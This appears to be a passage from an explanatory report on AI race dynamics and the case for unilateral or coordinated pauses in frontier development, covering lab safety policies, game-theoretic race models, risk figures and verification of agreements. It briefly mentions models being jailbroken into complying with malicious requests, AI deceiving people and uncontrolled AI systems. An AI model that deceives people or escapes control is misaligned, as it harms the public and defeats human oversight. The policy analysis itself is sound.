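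In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) reports that the company hopes others will do the same. On 5 December the news was five days old, too recent for anyone to have matched or exploited the delay. Meanwhile, OpenAI was proposing shared limits that developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. It argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and said its own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

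### Why weeks say little about a year

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial for Anthropic's position against OpenAI, but much too short to show what Chinese companies would do if the Americans stopped.

Suppose a leader six units ahead stops completely for six weeks. By Gan's formula, a follower that does all its own research, at one unit a month, cuts the gap to 4.6 units, while one that gets four-fifths of its progress from copying cuts it to 4.7. No benchmark could detect that difference, though it would grow to six units if the pause lasted a year. Watching short pauses therefore can't settle how much followers depend on copying, which is the question that divides the two sides of the debate about restraint.

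The real pauses were also partial. OpenAI kept training smaller models, and Anthropic's researchers can use the six weeks to run experiments or improve existing models. If those experiments improve the next run, they might make up for much of the delay.

Rivals need time to respond as well. In a year, a Chinese company could order a new data centre, hire a large team and complete a typical frontier training run, but six weeks is too short for even the training run. A year would also give the Chinese government time to decide to pool the country's chips. The secret Soviet germ programme took shape over several years after Nixon's announcement. A long pause would also give rivals time to join in, and a short pause can't test whether they would do that either.

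### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The large AI companies have published policies that set the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Several allow a company to use weaker safeguards if its competitors do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

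Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause that applied if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says more generally that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

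These clauses make sense for misuse, since strict limits protect few people once criminals can download an equivalent model. They make less sense for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled AI system adds danger even if one already exists.

Open-weight followers are four to seven months behind in hacking, so such a clause could apply within months of a new capability appearing. Researchers got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with simple techniques, and the model is arguably the kind of release that OpenAI's clause describes. A strict rule of this type may therefore bind a leader only for about as long as it stays ahead.

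In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project sharing its values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter lists a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI has not applied this clause to Anthropic, though the two companies now endorse much the same slowdown. In September OpenAI instead promised to work with other leading developers on common standards and to argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop.

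In February 2026 Anthropic went further than its old clause and dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Nine months later the company delayed its next model anyway, though no rule required it and competitors were still racing.

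## Whether slowing down alone lowers the total risk

A leader could stay ahead throughout a slowdown and still leave the world no safer. It might waste the extra time, or the follower might build a dangerous system a little later. The total risk is the chance that anybody's AI causes a catastrophe, and the leader controls only part of that.

Suppose a leader that races has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a year of safety work would halve that to 15 per cent. A less careful follower has a 40 per cent chance. If the first system to arrive also protects everyone from the second, only the winner's precautions matter. Waiting a year then lowers the total risk if the follower has less than a 60 per cent chance of overtaking. At 60 per cent, the total risk is the same as if the leader had raced, because 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 40 = 30.

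If the first system doesn't protect anyone from the second, both developers have to avoid disaster. If their risks are independent, the total risk is 58 per cent when the leader races and 49 per cent when it waits. If the follower also adopted the leader's safety methods and halved its own risk, the total would fall to 32 per cent. In this example, the follower's use of those methods lowers the total risk by almost twice as much as the leader's own use of them.

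Safety researchers also need useful work to do during the year. Amodei thinks they had little in 2023, when people first proposed a pause, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers would have learned little about later dangers by studying them. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models.

### What close rivals do to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

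A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can match its score only by choosing s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower gives up as long as the second amount is at least as large, so the safest choice that still wins the race for the leader is

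s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If it is 0.6 ahead, the chance is 40 per cent. In both cases the leader gives up its whole lead for safety, so it takes fewer precautions when its rival is close. Halving the enmity would let the leader that is 0.2 ahead double its safety level.

Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

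| Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams' capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the 50 per cent in the table becomes 80 per cent.

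In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states have scores k₁ and k₂, again capability minus safety, and the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 60 per cent of the time if m is 2 and 98 per cent of the time if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

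Luck also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut corners when they learn they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when m is above 6, and makes less decisive races safer. They cite the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States rushed to build missiles. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four.

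In a version of the model where the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, each state cuts its own safety, because it bears the full loss of speed but shares the benefit with its rival. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, safety falls by 45 per cent unless it was already at or near the maximum.

These models suggest that a lead gives the leader room to be cautious, but that the leader should be careful about using up the whole lead in public. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, gives a further reason for such care. In that model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, and a long pause might let it catch up.

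### Gan's risk figures

The race models have no calendar, so they can't show what a 12-month pause would do. *Agreements Have a Clock* can, because Gan's fuller model also follows the danger month by month. The chance of catastrophe in a given month depends on

(h + k × speed) · e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having a model as capable as the current one, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. An ordinary year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 per cent of what it would have been. If a leader pauses for a year and moves all its research compute to safety, the formula for S implies a cut to about 11 per cent.

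In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and 27 per cent if both pause. Gan calls these numbers illustrative. The model starts from the AI Futures Project's example, in which full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk.

The fall from 80 to 29 depends on a strong assumption. The danger from both countries ends when either one reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because the winner uses it to protect everyone. Gan also ran the model with each country remaining dangerous until it reached that level itself:

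| What the leader does while the follower races | First arrival ends the danger | Danger lasts until both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses 12 months for safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Puts 5% of compute into capabilities and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Obeys a fixed monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |

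Under the harsher assumption, a 12-month pause lowers the risk by only five percentage points. The pause helps much more if the follower also makes faster progress on safety. In the model's default case, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it learned equally fast, the pause would lower the risk from 94 per cent to 62 per cent. If it still learned half as fast but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would fall to 47 per cent. A leader that pauses alone should therefore publish its safety methods, even if it keeps everything else secret.

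The third row shows what happens if the leader wastes the time. The risk barely falls, and the follower overtakes.

### Rules that make one country safer and the world less safe

When the leader is considered alone, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the risk from its AI from 75 per cent to 65. But with a racing follower, the ceiling raises the total risk from 80 per cent to 97, and the follower's contribution rises from 13 percentage points to 47. The ceiling slows the leader most towards the end, so the follower nearly catches up, with equally dangerous models and weaker precautions. It also keeps delaying the point at which the danger would end. Making researchers use older models has a similar effect.

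A fixed limit on research compute works better because it spreads the delay more evenly, but it can still be too strict. If the leader cuts capabilities research to 0.85 per cent of its compute, barely enough to stay ahead, the total risk is 67 per cent, nearly all of it from the follower.

The AI Futures Project has a good reason to prefer slowing down late. Better AI can do more of the safety research by then, so each month of delay is worth more. Its answer to the 97 per cent is that the government could relax the proposed risk limit if China sped up. That would avoid the worst result in the table, provided that officials noticed China's progress in time. The project also acknowledges that early delay may be better where theft and distillation are easy.

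### Somebody else will build it anyway

Developers often defend racing by saying that if they stopped, somebody less careful would build the same thing. This is nearly true if one American company stops, but less true if they all do, because followers that depend on copying them would take longer to build it. The argument also assumes that one more dangerous system adds no risk, which is wrong if the danger doesn't end when the first one arrives.

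Another problem is that every developer can argue that its rivals will build the technology anyway. Gan illustrates this with a game between two countries. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0. Each is right to predict that the other will advance anyway, but both end up worse off than if they had held back.

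Amodei's defence of building frontier AI relies on changing how others build it. In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. His first step towards pacing was to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic lost little of its lead by doing so, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

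That is some evidence that a leader's example can spread. But a company can admit evaluators without falling behind, whereas slowing down to match a rival means giving up progress. Competition for recruits in San Francisco also has little influence on laboratories in Beijing. Amodei's later steps therefore require democratic governments to coordinate their companies and then seek limits with China. OpenAI also wants governments involved, and its *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI. Until governments decide, though, each company is choosing its own pace, even if it goes at full speed.

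### Why an agreement can last longer

In Gan's example, a mutual pause of 12 months is barely safer than a lone one, but it can continue, whereas a leader that pauses alone has lost its lead by then. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 per cent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 per cent. These figures again assume that the first arrival ends the danger. Without that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a risk of 79 per cent, though matched safety research would lower it.

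Each country could gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so they need inspections. If inspectors would uncover a secret programme at a rate of m per month, the chance of catching it within w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

where w is the time before the cheat catches up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so w shrinks, as the earlier calculation of catch-up times showed. Inspections then have to become more intensive, and eventually they cost more than the agreement is worth.

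With the payoffs above, Gan finds that this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting at all. If the two countries also do the same safety research and verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months, because holding back becomes more attractive to both.

Those payoffs assume milder risks than the rest of the model. Fear of catastrophe makes an agreement more valuable, but it can also make it harder to enforce. If governments believed that a race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather fall behind than restart when it caught the follower cheating. It could not credibly threaten to restart until safety research had made racing less dangerous. In that case, at the original cost of inspections, the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

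### Plan A and the alternatives

The best-known proposal for such an agreement is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its Plan A describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from about 2030 to 2040. According to Timewell, a Japanese website, *AI 2040* also sketches plans for sabotaging China (Plan B), using some of the American lead for safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S).

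Plan C is closest to unilateral restraint. The project suggests that slowing at home might be a good place to start. In its worked example, domestic rules cut the risk from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead. But 40 per cent is still enormous. With three frontier companies, that is roughly a 1 per cent risk per company each month. The project compares this with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

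Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept a deal because it has similar fears and is losing, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither side would have to trust the other, because they would jointly control the supply of new chips, move existing ones to inspected data centres and monitor what ran there. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of all chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage.

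Plan A includes a pause of about five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Gan's cheat can secretly run its full research programme on a growing stock of chips, while Plan A's cheat has only the hidden 1.5 per cent. But a government could also break the deal openly by expelling the inspectors and using all its chips. Compute growth would make that more tempting each year, so Gan's warning still applies.

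Alexander accepts that the agreement can't last forever. He points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Better chips and methods would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware too small to track. He therefore wants the two countries in the agreement to finish the safety work within a decade or two.

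*What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls Plan A the best published blueprint but says its weakest point is leaders' conduct rather than technology. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't guarantee that leaders will keep wanting the deal. Supporters of Plan C can fairly reply that their plan doesn't need China's consent, though they still have to accept whatever the follower does after the lead runs out.

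### How much safety costs

Even a small slowdown can include useful precautions. Before the pacing debate began, Alexander estimated the cost of typical safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The bills he considered asked companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He estimated that the tests would cost about $25 million for a model that might cost $25 billion or more to train. Including staff and delays, he put the total at 1 per cent of training costs, with perhaps another 1 per cent for the next round of rules. Together, these costs would reduce an American compute advantage of ten to one to about 9.8 to one.

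If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier examples, a 2 per cent increase in cost shortens the lead by about three days. Even ten rules that each added 10 per cent would shorten it by only 3.6 months. Alexander argues that selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage, and that some safety rules would protect the lead by making companies guard their weights better.

This is a strong case for testing and disclosure, but it doesn't extend to the proposals of late 2026. The cap that Larsen and Dean suggest would cut their sample company's capabilities research by more than three-quarters. Alexander thought that people might eventually propose rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially, and he said that competition with China would then be a relevant objection.

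*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes putting off that choice by having governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if they need to. This gives up almost none of the lead, and a government that has already trained its inspectors can act faster in an emergency. But if dangerous progress takes only months, a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late to act.

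### Widening the lead first

In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies should build a larger lead over China, partly for safety reasons. It said that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and that governments hesitate to regulate them. It added that Chinese laboratories seemed less careful. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

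Anthropic also fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI could automate repression, and it thinks China would negotiate more seriously if it were behind in AI. The first race model supports part of this argument, since a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions.

But in that model the leader spends its lead on safety. A government that widened its lead and kept racing would get none of the benefit. A larger lead could also make an agreement harder to keep. In Gan's game, if the leader expects to end up with 55 per cent of control after a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts 10.8 months instead of 18.9. A wider lead would also give the leader more time to respond to cheating, but Gan doesn't work out which effect is larger.

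*The IAEA Solution* proposes a different use for a lead, in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This is the reverse of cutting off every channel. The leader would have to choose carefully what to share, since many AI methods are useful for both safe and dangerous work.

### Whether China is racing at all

Some critics think talk of a race creates the danger it describes. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that pushing to win would be a major blunder even if America could keep superintelligence under perfect control. It asks readers to imagine China in the lead. The American government would hardly wait calmly for China to become unbeatable, and the Chinese government might not wait either if America were ahead. Amodei's June 2026 essay favoured an alliance of democracies behind export controls, and The Decoder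 described the essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

Alexander gives a more practical reason to doubt that there is a race. He describes China's strategy as "fast follow" and says its leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence, so they accept models one or two years behind and hope to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. If he is right, a slowdown at the frontier would mostly slow China too, and restraint would be fairly safe.

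The best reply is that China could change its strategy faster than the United States could regain a lost lead. China already has capable laboratories and spends heavily on chips, and an American halt would make overtaking look possible for the first time. After Nixon gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union built its largest programme to develop them. China might not do the same with AI, but the United States can't safely rely on that without some way to check. A modest, reversible slowdown would give some evidence of how China would respond, if it lasted long enough for a response to be visible.

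### The case against any slowdown

Other opponents object to delay itself, because AI might cure diseases and people could die waiting for those cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this objection seriously. Alexander, who supports Plan A, says that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets. He adds that delay leaves the world exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent.

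He replies that if AI is as powerful as the optimists hope, even a cautious path would be very fast. He imagines cures for cancer in 2035. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project likewise doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only postpone it until the world is ready.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. By a rough calculation, a one-year delay would then save more of the people now living than would die because of it, provided it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller.

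However, only the reduction in total risk counts. If the leader's delay just lets a less careful follower arrive first, people wait a year for the cures without being any safer. Anyone who puts the total risk of extinction below 0.75 per cent would reject even a delay that removed all of it on these terms, because the reduction would be too small to justify the wait.
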